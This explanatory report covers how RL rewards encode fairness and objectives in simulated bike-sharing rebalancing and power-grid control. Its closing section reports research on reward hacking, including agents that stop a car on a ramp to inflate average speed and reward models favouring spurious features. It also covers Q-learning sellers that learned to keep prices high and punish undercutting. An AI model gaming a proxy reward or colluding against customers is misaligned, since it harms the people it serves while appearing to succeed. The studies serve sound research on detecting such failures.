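reward = −v − (1 + βχ)f − 0.3c

Here v is the cost of a truck visit, or zero if no truck comes, and f is the number of service failures. The last term penalises clutter on the pavements. In it, c is the gap between the number of bikes and the expected demand, less a tolerance. The designers set χ (chi) at 1 for remote areas, 0.4 for peripheral areas and −1 for central ones. The weight β (beta) controls how much the difference between areas matters. At β = 0, every failure carries a penalty of 1.

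A visit costs 20 in a remote area, 8 in a peripheral one and 2 in a central one. If clutter and discounting are ignored, the number of failures a visit must prevent to be worthwhile is its cost divided by the cost of a failure.

| Area | Cost of a visit | Cost of a failure at β = 0 | Failures to prevent at β = 0 | Cost of a failure at β = 1 | Failures to prevent at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
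| Remote | 20 | 1 | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Peripheral | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| Central | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | No number is enough |

Without the fairness term, then, a truck has to prevent ten times as many failures in a remote area as in a central one to justify a visit. Discounting makes the remote visit even less attractive. Suppose the truck leaves the maximum of 30 bikes and they prevent 6 failures a day for five days. The discount factor is 0.9 per half-day, so each day counts 0.81 times as much as the one before, and the prevented failures are worth about 20.6 in total. That is barely enough to justify the visit, even before subtracting the clutter penalty for bikes waiting in the street. At β = 1 the same delivery is worth about 41, which clearly justifies the visit.

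The improvement for remote areas comes with a weaker incentive to serve the centre. Above a β of about 0.82, a visit has to prevent more failures in a central area than in a remote one to be worthwhile. At β = 0.9, it has to prevent 20 in a central area, the same number as in remote areas at the start. At β = 1, preventing a central failure earns nothing, and the agent has a reason to visit the centre only because the clutter term also penalises a stock far below expected demand. If an operator raised β above 1, the agent would earn points for each rider who failed to find a bike in the centre.

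Areas in the model share neither trucks nor bikes, so the centre loses only because χ is negative there. Values of 1, 0.4 and 0, from remote areas to the centre, would still double the penalty for a remote failure at β = 1 and would keep the penalty for a central failure at 1. Cederle and colleagues let the system's designers choose χ, provided its values fall towards the centre.

### Less inequality, at a price

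To measure inequality, the Padua researchers calculate a failure rate for each category of area and apply the Gini index to those rates. The index does not reflect the overall level of service, so failure rates of 2, 4 and 6 per cent give the same score, 0.22, as rates of 20, 40 and 60 per cent. An operator can therefore lower the index either by improving service in the suburbs or by letting it get worse in the centre.

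Both seem to happen in the simulations. As β rises, total failures relative to expected demand fall, which the researchers attribute to better service in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. However, in the preprint of the fairness paper, Cederle, Piron and colleagues (2024) found that some settings close to β = 1 were not on the Pareto front for cost and inequality. They attribute this to the agent almost ignoring the most central areas.

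The percentages vary with the model. In the published version, inequality fell by up to 85 per cent for a 30 per cent rise in cost. In the preprint, it fell by 80.2 per cent for a 31.8 per cent rise in cost with four categories of area, and by 81.6 per cent for a 34.4 per cent rise with five. In the three-area version, inequality fell by 77.56 per cent and cost rose by 43.05 per cent. Across these models, which belong to the same family, a modest rise in cost brings a large fall in inequality.

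The preprint and three-area figures are each for a favourable value of β. The researchers tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and highlighted the one with the largest percentage fall in inequality for each 1 per cent rise in cost. A city could reasonably prefer a different value, for example if it could afford to spend only 10 per cent more.

"Cost" does not mean money here either. It is another weighted sum:

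cost = truck visits + 10 × failures relative to demand + 0.01 × number of bikes

The simulator averages each quantity over the test days, and truck visits have the same weights as in the reward. A thousand extra bikes add 10 to the cost, half as much as one visit to a remote area. An operator who has to buy and maintain the bikes might give them more weight, and the fairer policies need considerably more bikes as well as more truck visits. However, the 30 per cent rise in cost is already net of the benefit from preventing failures.

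The failure term uses the failure rate in each area and ignores how many riders are affected. In the three-area version, a central area receives about 250 requests a day and a remote one about 28, but a given failure rate adds about the same penalty in both. This favours quiet districts, which may be right for a service meant to cover the whole city. Counting riders instead would give a different figure for the price of fairness.

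### Caps instead of weights in The Hague

An official who wants suburban riders to find a bike nine times out of ten cannot easily work out which value of β will achieve this. In the supplementary information to *Meeting equity requirements in shared micromobility rebalancing*, Rota, Ponnambalam and Simão let the official state the requirement directly by turning the Padua model into a constrained MDP with a cap on the failure rate. They apply the method to The Hague.

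During training, the program attaches a price, λ (lambda), to failures in each category of area and each half of the day. At regular intervals it compares the failure rate r with the cap. The standard form of this update is:

new λ = max(0, old λ + η(r − cap))

The small number η (eta) sets the size of the adjustment. If too many riders cannot get a bike, the penalty rises and the agent has more reason to send a truck. If the area stays within its cap, the penalty falls, but never below zero. So a cap cannot give the agent a reason to leave riders stranded in the centre, as a β above 1 would.

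Rota and colleagues tested this on the Padua group's synthetic scenarios with two, three, four and five categories. Without a cap, the worst morning failure rate in the two-, three- and four-category scenarios was about 25 per cent. The three-area demand figures imply the same rate for a remote area that no truck ever visits, which suggests that the uncapped agent largely left such areas without rebalancing. With a cap, the agent stayed within the cap at every level they tried, and rebalancing cost more as the cap became tighter.

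With a cap of 10 per cent, at most 2.4 of the 24 requests on an average morning could fail, so the truck would have to supply bikes for about 3.6 of the 6 riders who would otherwise go without. A council can debate that cap without knowing anything about λ. But the council has to pay for the result, and it won't know whether the last few percentage points are very expensive unless someone also publishes the cost at several levels, as Rota and colleagues do.

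The penalty on failures does not settle during training. In the most peripheral areas, the morning penalty rises sharply at first, falls once the agent has cut failures, and rises again as failures creep back up. The final policy keeps failures within a range that meets the cap on average. If the system kept learning while in service, residents might notice this cycle as good months followed by bad ones. Rota and colleagues suggest damping the updates to reduce these swings.

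The Hague study also needed a different model of demand. The Padua simulator draws a single number each hour for arrivals minus departures. Two arrivals and no departures give the same result as twelve arrivals and ten departures, but in the busier hour some of the ten riders may have come before the bikes and found none. Rota and colleagues generate arrivals and departures separately and shuffle them into a random order, so that each rider either finds a bike or doesn't. The older method can therefore miss failures, especially in busy areas with few bikes in stock.

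The simulation divides The Hague into 20 zones served by the bike-sharing company Donkey Republic. The four most peripheral zones have room for 240 bikes in total, and the four most central have room for 1,056. Only 12 per cent of addresses have no station within 500 metres, so most residents live near one. The agent can influence whether they find a bike there.

Rota and colleagues had no records of shared-bike trips, so they estimated demand from the Dutch national travel survey. They say that their figures on access to bikes motivate the design rather than validate it. The study's geography is more realistic than the Padua model's, but the study cannot show that a truck following the policy would meet the cap on real streets.

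Caps resemble the conditions that cities already attach to permits. NITC's *Shared Micromobility Equity*, from a transport research centre at Portland State University, reviewed 239 programmes and found equity requirements in 62 per cent of them. Many of these requirements concerned how people pay or book, such as reduced fares or a way to rent without a smartphone. An agent that can meet a cap is of little use, though, unless the city checks the failure rate. Most programmes required companies to share data, but only 15 per cent rewarded or enforced compliance with the equity requirements.

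### Shared trucks, rival companies and open weights

In the simulation of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the truck can be in only one place at a time, a restriction missing from the Padua model. The researchers report that a single truck, moving all day, greatly reduced the number of times riders found no bike, while limiting spatial inequality and "mobility deserts". The main terms of its reward are for ending shortages wherever they occur, with no extra weight for poorer or more distant districts. Fairness and efficiency may therefore conflict less when a truck can respond during the day. However, the simulated area is small, so the truck never has to make the long drives to suburbs that bring fairness into conflict with efficiency in Padua. *Bridging Policy and Real-World Dynamics* (2026) goes further by using a large language model to help rebalancing adapt to unexpected situations, and it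 includes a measure of equity.

In many cities, several vehicle-sharing companies compete, and none is responsible for service across the whole city. *REALISM* (2025) proposes that the city act as a regulator. Each company keeps adjusting where it puts its vehicles to maximise its profit, and the regulator responds with feedback that nudges the plans towards citywide goals. Using data on electric scooters in Chicago, the study reports improvements of at least 39.93 per cent in the equity of vehicle usage and 1.82 per cent in the demand met.

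*REALISM* is also sceptical of strict rules, such as a minimum number of vehicles in certain areas, which it argues have not achieved city-wide goals. This is not necessarily evidence against the caps in The Hague, because a company can meet a minimum by parking scooters where nobody wants them, whereas a cap on failures concerns what riders find. But the simulated operator in The Hague has no competitors and trains with the cap built in, while *REALISM* deals with companies whose interests differ from the city's. Its results depend on how those companies respond to the feedback, and a real company might ignore the feedback if following it reduced profits.

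*Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2024) trains an agent to learn a set of policies that people can choose from, instead of fixing a weight before training. To keep the set manageable, the method discards any policy that another policy beats on Lorenz dominance, a test from the study of inequality.

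The test lists what each district receives under a plan, from the worst-off to the best-off, and keeps a running total. One plan Lorenz-dominates another if its running total is never lower and is higher at least once. For example, three plans might provide these numbers of trips.

| Plan | Trips per district, worst-off first | Running totals |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20, 60 | 10, 30, 90 |
| B | 20, 30, 40 | 20, 50, 90 |
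| C | 25, 26, 30 | 25, 51, 81 |

Plan B dominates plan A because it provides as many trips and shares them more equally. Neither B nor C dominates the other, because B provides more trips overall and C does more for the worst-off district. The agent would discard A and present B and C. An ordinary Pareto front might keep all three, because only A gives any district as many as 60 trips.

Michailidis and colleagues tested the method on simulated transport planning in Xi'an and Amsterdam, not on bike rebalancing. The method lets people see what each option would do before they decide on weights, which is better than guessing at β, but they still have to decide. Its fairness test assumes that a more equal division of the same total is always better and that it makes no difference which district is worst off. A city that wants to make up for decades of neglect in one district would not accept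 the second assumption. Someone also has to set a parameter, added by the researchers, that controls how strictly the test is applied.

### Riders missing from the demand figures

All of these methods need an estimate of how many people want a bike in each place. The estimate is least reliable where service has been poor, because operators' trip records omit people who found no bikes and took the bus, as well as people who stopped looking years ago.

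The remote area in the Padua model shows how this can mislead an agent. Each morning 24 people want a bike and 6 find none. Suppose those 6 give up and buy bus passes. With 18 requests for 18 bikes, the average failure rate falls from 25 per cent to roughly zero. Nobody has gained a ride, but the Gini index may improve and the area easily meets its cap. If engineers then retrained the agent on the new demand, it would have even less incentive to send a truck.

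The simulator cannot produce this result by itself because its riders, like those in the Cambridge simulation, never change their habits. Cederle and colleagues set low demand in remote areas partly because those areas are underserved and poorer, then hold that demand fixed however much the service improves. The model leaves out the possibility that more people might cycle if they could rely on finding a bike, which is one of the main arguments for serving such districts. It could equally overstate the benefit if people there stay away because of fares, steep hills or dangerous roads. A travel survey like the one used for The Hague partly avoids this problem because it includes journeys by people who never rent a shared bike. But it cannot show how many of them would rent one, and it misses journeys that people never made.

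Distance from the centre is also a poor proxy for poverty. The Padua studies cite research that shared bikes and scooters are more available in wealthier areas, but their reward does not include income. At β = 1 it would double the penalty for a failure in a wealthy suburb and remove the penalty for one in a poor district next to the main station. The categories in The Hague combine departures, address density and the number of non-residential activities such as shops and offices, so a crowded low-income neighbourhood could rank among the most central. Measurements of bike access in actual cities can show how closely distance and poverty coincide. Where they do not coincide, an agent could achieve a perfect Gini score across the simulator's categories while poorer residents within each category found fewer bikes than their neighbours.

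## Simulation studies of electricity grids

The objective of an electricity grid seems easier to write as a reward than that of a bike-sharing system, and may be the easiest of any public system, because nearly everyone wants the power to stay on. Since 2019, researchers have trained RL agents on simulated transmission grids, the high-voltage networks that carry electricity from power stations to towns.

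### What an operator decides

Engineers in a control room watch a transmission grid day and night. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* that these engineers have to keep the flow on every line below a thermal limit, keep the voltage within a safe range, and balance generation with consumption. An overloaded line heats up and sags towards the ground. If it disconnects, its power shifts to other lines and may overload them too, so a local fault can become a blackout.

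The cheapest remedy is switching. An operator can disconnect a line, or split a substation by dividing its equipment between two separate metal bars (busbars), so that power takes a different route. Operators can also pay power stations to produce more or less than they had planned (redispatching), tell wind or solar farms to cut their output (curtailment), or cut off some customers (load shedding).

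Switching attracts RL researchers because it costs almost nothing and there are too many options to check them all. A single large substation can have more than 65,000 configurations. Van der Sar and colleagues report that conventional optimisation methods do not scale to problems of this size, so operators often rely on experience. They also cite forecasts that Dutch energy consumption will grow by 30 per cent between 2024 and 2033, while the share of sources that operators can control falls by about 40 per cent. RL does the slow search during training, as it did for the bike truck.

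### The competition and its score

In 2019 RTE, the company that runs France's transmission grid, launched a series of competitions called "Learning to Run a Power Network". From 2020 they used RTE's open-source simulator, Grid2Op. The simulated grid's state includes the output of each generator, the demand at each point, the flow on each line and how the grid is connected. Every five simulated minutes the agent can switch equipment and, in later rounds, redispatch generators, curtail renewables or use batteries. The simulator calculates the new flows and disconnects any line overloaded for too long. Demand and weather come from prepared scenarios. Some rounds added an "opponent", a program that disconnects lines without warning.

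The organisers have changed the score several times. In 2019 it was the total spare capacity on the lines, or zero for any scenario that ended in failure, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019). The 2020 rounds scored operating cost instead. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a scale on which an immediate blackout scores −100, doing nothing scores 0, completing the scenario scores 80, and completing it cheaply scores up to 100.

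Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, list the components of the cost for the 2022 round:

- losses: the electricity that turns to heat in the lines, multiplied by the current price;
- operation: the cost of redispatching, curtailment and battery use;
- blackout: if the agent fails, all the electricity it still had to supply before the end of the scenario, multiplied by the current price.

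Grid2Op's basic cost formula uses the price of the most expensive generator running. If this is €80 per megawatt-hour (MWh), the lines lose 20 megawatts (MW) and the agent has redispatched 30 MW, five minutes of operation cost 50 × 80 / 12, or about €333. If the grid fails with a day left and an average demand of 1,000 MW, the blackout costs 24,000 × 80, or €1.92 million. This equals twenty days of losses and redispatching at the earlier rate, so the agent saves far more by avoiding a blackout than by reducing those operating costs.

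Even competitors can find the scale confusing. In *0 Score Issue*, djmax008 (2020) asked on the competition's forum why an agent that had survived a whole scenario scored zero. An organiser replied that an agent that did nothing would also have survived, and that this agent had not reduced the losses. An average score of 59 therefore does not mean that an agent survived 59 per cent of the time.

Competitors do not have to train their agents on the official score. Van der Sar and colleagues collected the rewards that competitors wrote themselves, some of which they could find only in the program code. One common reward adds up a term for each line, based on its margin M, the unused fraction of its capacity:

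R = Σ (1 − (1 − M)²), with M = 0 for an overloaded line.

Another reward function depends only on the load on the most heavily loaded line. If ρ is that load as a fraction of the line's limit, the reward is 2 − ρ when ρ is below 0.95 and 2 − 2ρ otherwise.

These two rewards can rank the safety of two states differently. If two lines both run at 90 per cent of their limits, the first reward gives 0.38 and the second 1.1. If one line runs at 50 per cent and the other at 105 per cent, the first gives 0.75 and the second −0.1. The first reward is therefore higher in the state with an overload. The simulator disconnects an overloaded line if the agent does not relieve it within about ten minutes, so an agent that plans far enough ahead should still avoid this state, but one with a low discount factor might not.

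### From 965 scenarios to RL2Grid

In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on a grid with 14 substations, 20 lines and 5 generators. The agent could only split substations, and it trained only on the week with the worst overload. They tested it on 1,000 one-week scenarios and reported that it operated the grid successfully in 965, compared with 297 for doing nothing.

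Because the agent acts partly at random, Subramanian and colleagues ran each scenario between 14 and 40 times and counted it as a success if the agent survived at least once. With 14 attempts per scenario, an agent that survived one run in five would pass about 96 per cent of scenarios. Their agent may have been much more reliable than that, but the figure of 965 is not evidence of it. They counted this way because they designed the agent to offer several suggestions for an operator to check. The method is fair for that use, but not for testing a system that acts alone. The overloads were also on the same line in every scenario.

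The competitions soon moved to harder grids. The main 2020 round had two tracks, with grids of 36 and 118 substations, and attracted more than 300 participants. A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both tracks, scoring 59.26 and 51.06. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) compares agents from rounds with and without an opponent that disconnects lines. An agent from the round without an opponent did much worse when one was added, and agents from the round with an opponent outperformed it even when there was none.

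The grid in the 2022 round had 118 substations and got less than 3 per cent of its electricity from fossil fuels. The winning team combined an RL agent for switching with a conventional optimiser for redispatching. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak et al., 2023) reports that this combination had a survival rate of 82 per cent, against 75 per cent for the optimiser alone, and 60 per cent lower redispatching costs. However, the second- and third-placed entries used no learned agent, and the second-placed team had tried RL without getting better results.

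*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) presents a standard set of tests built with several grid operators. Each run covers a month, and the survival rate is the share of that month for which the grid keeps working. The table shows results for PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, choosing among 50 switching actions. PPO ran alone, with a rule to do nothing while every line was below 95 per cent of its limit, or with a rule to restore the original layout whenever the grid was safe.

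| Simulated grid | PPO alone | With "do nothing" rule | With "restore layout" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, with line failures | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, maintenance only | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, with line failures and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

On the small grid, which has 14 substations, the problem looks nearly solved, but on the largest, which has 118, the best of these agents keeps the grid running for about eight days. Much of the improvement comes from rules that engineers wrote by hand. These figures probably understate what RL can do, because Marchesini and colleagues tested standard algorithms with a 48-hour limit on training, not the specialised systems that win competitions. They still show that an agent's results on a small grid are a poor predictor of how it will do on a much larger one.

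### One price for every customer

In the competitions, losing one small load ends the run just as a collapse of the whole grid does. With a day left in the example above, either would cost €1.92 million. An operator might disconnect one district to save the rest, but an agent in the competition would gain nothing from this. The simulator supports such disconnections, known as load shedding, but the 2022 list of permitted actions omits them. The competitions therefore cannot show whom an agent would choose to cut off.

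Suppose engineers gave an agent that choice and priced all undelivered electricity at €80 per MWh. The grid is 4 MW short for an hour. A hospital and an office park each use 4 MW, and the office park is empty for the weekend. Cutting off either costs €320, so the choice depends on the smaller terms in the score. If the hospital's longer line loses 0.3 MW as heat and the office park's line loses 0.1 MW, the two options compare as follows.

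| Choice | Undelivered electricity | Losses on the line still in use | Total at one price | Total if the hospital counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off the hospital | €320 | €8 | €328 | €3,208 |
| Cut off the office park | €320 | €24 | €344 | €344 |

If all load has the same price, the agent cuts off the hospital to save €16. A penalty for blackouts does not prevent this if it applies equally to everyone. For example, *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero, 2025) uses a formula that multiplies total load by one price and a penalty factor above 1. When the agent chooses between two equal loads, this factor raises both costs by the same amount, so the same load remains cheaper to cut.

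Any weight on the hospital's electricity above 1.05 would reverse this decision, but a harder case needs a larger weight. For example, the office park might already be off, and the only way to relieve an overloaded line might be to cut off either the hospital or 50 MW of homes. With a weight of 10, an hour without power costs €3,200 for the hospital and €4,000 for the homes, so the agent cuts off the hospital. With a weight of 20, it cuts off the homes. If a constraint requires that the hospital always have power, the agent cuts off the homes however many there are.

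Neither method is obviously right. Some of those homes may contain people who depend on medical equipment, while the hospital may have a backup generator that can run for several hours. The harm from cutting off the hospital would then be small at first and very large once the fuel ran out. A fixed price per MWh can't represent this change, and the state would have to include the remaining fuel to account for it.

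It would also have to include the hospital itself. In a transmission model, a "load" is the combined consumption below a transformer, where the transmission operator's responsibility generally ends. The hospital and the office park may be part of the same load, in which case no weight in the agent's reward can prioritize one over the other, and the company that runs the local network has to choose between them.

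An agent can violate a constraint even when it is trained to meet it. One version of RL2Grid permits no periods with unmet demand or an isolated section of grid. Marchesini and colleagues trained an agent on this version using adjustable penalties, the approach that kept failed bike trips within their caps in the simulation of The Hague. The grid agent often exceeded the limits, even with only 14 substations.

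The zero limit may be part of the reason. Violations can never be below a limit of zero, so under the standard update formula the penalty can only rise or stay the same. But the agent also did badly with a limit on overloaded lines that allowed some violations, so the zero limit cannot be the whole explanation. Marchesini and colleagues suggest that learning to perform well is harder in the constrained task.

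### Sharing the cuts

When several customers or producers could solve a problem, the best choice for the grid may be the same one every time. Research on frequency control illustrates this. The frequency of an alternating-current grid becomes unstable if a generator fails or demand jumps, and other parts of the grid have to compensate within seconds. Generators can help by producing more and consumers by using less. In *Reinforcement Learning Optimizes Power Dispatch in Decentralized Power Grid*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to divide this work among the points of a simplified British grid.

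After simulated generator failures, the agent cut the measure of frequency fluctuation from 0.171 to 0.0113, about a fifteenfold reduction. The paper's text gives the reduction as more than a hundredfold, but its table does not support that figure. The best of the hand-written rules reached 0.0373. The agent achieved its reduction partly by giving more of the work to generators close to the fault. The measure does not account for how often each place has to help. If the same approach governed household demand, people living near an unreliable power station could have to turn down their heating more often than everyone else.

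Solar curtailment raises the same issue. Suppose two solar farms each produce 40 MW, and a line they both use is overloaded by 10 MW. Because of where the farms are, each megawatt cut at farm A relieves the line by 0.5 MW, while each megawatt cut at farm B relieves it by 0.25 MW. Grid2Op's cost formula adds up curtailed energy without regard to who loses it, so the cheapest plan makes all the cuts at farm A. Sharing the cuts with farm B would curtail more energy in total.

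| Rule | Cut at farm A | Cut at farm B | Total cut | Cost for one hour at €80 per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total | 20 MW | 0 | 20 MW | €1,600 |
| No farm loses more than 40 per cent | 16 MW | 8 MW | 24 MW | €1,920 |
| Equal cuts | 13.3 MW | 13.3 MW | 26.7 MW | €2,133 |

Equal cuts waste a third more solar power. If the grid company pays farms for the electricity they could not sell, as RL2Grid assumes in its account of costs, farm A's owner may not mind its output being cut every time, and the plan that wastes the least power in total may be the best. That plan then affects whoever pays for the compensation. Households with rooftop panels and no compensation would have a stronger claim to equal treatment.

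Sharing outages can be much cheaper in load shedding. In a hypothetical grid, five districts each use 4 MW, and one is at the end of a long line that loses 0.2 MW more than the other lines. If undelivered electricity has the same price in every district, the agent cuts off the distant district every time, because this saves an extra €16 an hour. Over ten one-hour shortages, that district bears all ten hours without power. Taking turns would give each district two hours without power and add €128, or 4 per cent, to a bill of about €3,200.

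As with the Gini index for bikes, the agent can reliably rotate outages among districts only if its state includes a running total of each district's outages. An inequality penalty calculated separately for each shortage would be the same whichever district lost power, so it would give the agent no reason to rotate the outages.

### Do reliability rules settle the objective?

Grid engineers can reply that hospitals and rooftop panels are exceptions, and that the objective is clear for most of the year. Lines have thermal limits, and operators typically follow the N-1 standard, which requires the grid to remain secure if any single component fails. These rules are stricter and more precise than any a bike-sharing company has to follow. Fuxjäger and colleagues also note that in most periods the grid has no congestion and their agent has nothing to decide.

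Their results can be used to test this argument. They gave the combined system a setting, α, that controls how strongly it prefers switching over redispatching, and used the system to plan individual days on which the simulated grid would otherwise have been congested. The table gives congestion as a percentage of its level with no action. It gives switching and redispatching as percentages of the amounts in the plans that use only that method.

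| α | Congestion left | Switching | Redispatching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (redispatching only) | 0.68 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 2.82 | 95.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 56.59 | 20.38 |
| 0.75 | 0.37 | 84.61 | 3.35 |
| 1 (switching only) | 5.20 | 100 | 0 |

The rules eliminate the option of doing nothing and count strongly against using switching alone. But the three mixed settings all remove more than 99.5 per cent of the congestion while using very different amounts of redispatching. Redispatching costs money and often means burning more fossil fuel. Switching may wear out equipment, and Marchesini and colleagues report that engineers disagree about how often it is safe. Thermal limits alone are not enough to decide how to weigh these drawbacks. The amount of redispatching also changes unevenly with α, with most of the fall between 0.25 and 0.5.

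The plans also differ in their risks. When Fuxjäger and colleagues changed the wind forecasts after the agent had made its switching plans, more than 75 per cent of the actions still reduced congestion. A small share made it considerably worse than doing nothing would have, and the resulting overloads could be disastrous. An operator who worries most about rare failures might reasonably pay for more redispatching than the average results alone would justify.

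The Grid2Op competition score has changed over time, and each version ranks agents differently. By default, the 2021 score gives a weight of 0.7 to operating cost and 0.3 to raising an alarm when the agent needs human help, so ten points on cost count as much as about 23 points on alarms. The 2022 score charges a flat €10 per MWh for using batteries, instead of the price of the most expensive generator running. When that generator's price is €80 per MWh, the battery charge is one-eighth of what it would have been under the earlier rule. The 2023 score adds separate scores for the confidence of the agent's alerts and the use of new renewable sources. The organisers made these changes partly to set new research problems, and nobody derived the weights from the N-1 standard.

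The engineers' argument is therefore strongest when the grid has enough capacity to satisfy its rules and the available plans cost about the same. It is weaker when plans put the costs on different people, and weakest when someone has to lose power. A grid company may have a list of customers to protect in a shortage, which would settle the choice between the hospital and the office park. The agent's reward or constraints would still have to include that list.

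### Test grids and real ones

All these results come from simulations. Marchesini and colleagues point out that a real transmission grid can have hundreds or thousands of substations and connection points, while the largest test grid has 118 substations. The demand and generation data are realistic but synthetic. The simulated opponent disconnects a few lines at random or according to simple rules, whereas a real operator has to prepare for the loss of any component. Real operators cannot connect every piece of equipment to every busbar, and they do everything they can to prevent overheating instead of waiting for a line to disconnect.

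In the competitions, the simulator also handles two of the three basic operator duties that van der Sar and colleagues describe, voltage control and balancing generation with consumption. Subramanian and colleagues calculated only steady flows at five-minute intervals and left out the fast changes in between. A blackout like the one in South Australia, where wind farms suddenly cut their output after repeated disturbances, depends on those changes.

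Fuxjäger and colleagues expect smaller savings on a real grid, partly because operators may reject switching actions that bring little benefit. They propose an assistant that recommends actions and leaves the decision to a person. Subramanian and colleagues consider handing critical infrastructure to an algorithm undesirable, and infeasible for the foreseeable future. Such an assistant would need to work with people who are busy, tired or in a hurry. None of the simulations behind the survival rates above included a person with five minutes to decide whether to trust a suggestion.

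## Simulations with wrong rewards and competing learners

Researchers built the bike and grid simulations to find agents that do a job well, but others build simulations to study how agents fail. They give an agent a reward they know is wrong, let several agents compete, or have an agent interact with simulated people whose tastes it can change. Simulation suits this work because nobody would knowingly give a hospital a faulty dosing program, and because a simulator can calculate both the true objective and the proxy.

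### Rewards made wrong on purpose

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated settings: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and a video game. They paired each flawed reward with a true reward that the agent never saw. They trained agents of differing capability by varying how large the neural network was, how long it trained, how finely the agent could choose its actions, and how noisy its observations were.

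In one traffic simulation, cars join a highway from a ramp. A program that imitates human drivers controls most of the cars, and the agent controls the rest by setting their acceleration. The true objective is a short average journey time, but the flawed reward is the average speed of all the cars, which sounds equivalent.

Suppose twenty cars are on the highway, the agent's car is on the ramp, and every car has a kilometre to go. If the agent's car merges, all 21 slow to 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it stops on the ramp, the other twenty continue at 25 metres per second. The average speed is 23.8 metres per second, even counting the stationary car, so the reward is higher. But if the stopped car takes ten minutes to finish its journey, the average journey time rises to about 67 seconds. The average journey time keeps rising the longer the car is delayed, while the car's effect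 on average speed is limited because its speed can't fall below zero.

Pan and colleagues found that agents with small networks let the car merge, while agents with larger networks learned to keep it from merging. The larger networks were better at maximising the reward they were given, and this made traffic worse.

Of the nine flawed rewards, five led to lower true performance as agents became more capable. In four of those five cases the fall was sudden, because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour once it passed a threshold of capability. Testing a small system before buying a larger one may not reveal this problem, since the proxy and the true objective can improve together below the threshold. Pan and colleagues therefore suggest comparing a new policy's behaviour with that of a trusted one, and they offer several simple detectors for this.

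The researchers wrote the "true" rewards as well as the flawed ones, so what they count as a failure is open to dispute. In the epidemic simulation, the agent tightens or relaxes social-distancing rules, and the flawed reward leaves out the political cost. The larger policy imposed restrictions much earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the general level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure because people faced strict rules when few were visibly ill, though some epidemiologists would call it good management. In the insulin simulation, the flawed reward replaces the expected cost of treatment with a measure of medical risk, and a patient with generous insurance might prefer the flawed version. The highway case is less open to dispute, because hardly anyone would defend leaving a car on the ramp.

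Checking beforehand that a proxy tends to rise with the true reward is not enough either. Pan and colleagues observed reward hacking even where the two were positively correlated. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a theoretical reason, in an analysis of systems trained on people's preferences. It treats the learned reward as a mixture:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

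Here q is how acceptable an output really is, s is a spurious feature that happened to earn approval in the training data, and α is the reward's weight on q, with the rest on s. If α is 0.6, an output with q = 0.9 and s = 0.2 scores 0.62, while a worse one with q = 0.6 and s = 0.9 scores 0.72. The reward may still predict quality well across ordinary outputs, but a strong optimiser finds the highest-scoring ones, whose scores may depend more on s than on q. The analysis includes an example in which training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive. This result about a model is consistent with the 2022 experiments but does not replicate them.

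### Sellers that learned to keep prices high

In simulated markets, a reward can match exactly what each seller wants and still lead to harm for customers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put two simulated sellers in a market and rewarded each with its own profit. The sellers could not send each other messages and started with no information about the market.

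The sellers used Q-learning, which estimates returns as the bike truck's program did, but stores the estimates in a table instead of a neural network. The state was the pair of prices charged in the previous period. Each seller had 15 prices to choose from, so each table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 cells. In the main experiment, each update moved one estimate 15 per cent of the way towards the latest result, and the discount factor was 0.95. The sellers chose prices at random at first and gradually experimented less. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 such pairs, each until neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

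With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price in this market is about 1.47, and the price that would maximise the sellers' joint profit is about 1.92. On a scale where 0 per cent is the profit under competition and 100 per cent is the profit under a perfect monopoly, the sellers averaged 85 per cent in the main experiment, and between 70 and 90 per cent across a wide range of learning and exploration settings. Under the model's demand formula, 85 per cent means that each seller earned roughly 44 per cent more than under competition. When the two sellers settled on the same price, it was most often 1.78, 21 per cent above the competitive price.

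High prices alone do not prove collusion, because badly trained software might fail to learn that a price cut would be profitable. Economists use the term only for arrangements in which sellers punish anyone who undercuts them. Calvano and colleagues tested for punishment by waiting until prices had settled, forcing one seller to cut its price for a single period, and observing what happened.

The other seller responded by cutting its price by about 13 per cent, from 1.78 to around 1.54. The seller that had been made to cheat also priced near that level, and both returned to their earlier prices over the next five to seven periods. The demand formula shows why cheating was unprofitable. At 1.78 each seller earns about 0.32 per period. Cutting to 1.60 raises the cheater's profit by about 0.03, but in the next period, with both prices near 1.54, it earns about 0.07 less than it would have without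 cheating, and the losses continue until prices recover. In more than 95 per cent of cases the price cut lowered the cheater's total discounted profit, typically by 3 to 4 per cent.

The sellers learned this response without being programmed to. They tried many price cuts while experimenting, and their estimates of the value of undercutting came to reflect the low profits that followed. After small forced cuts, both sellers priced even lower than the cut price. This makes sense as a punishment and is hard to explain as a gradual return to their usual prices.

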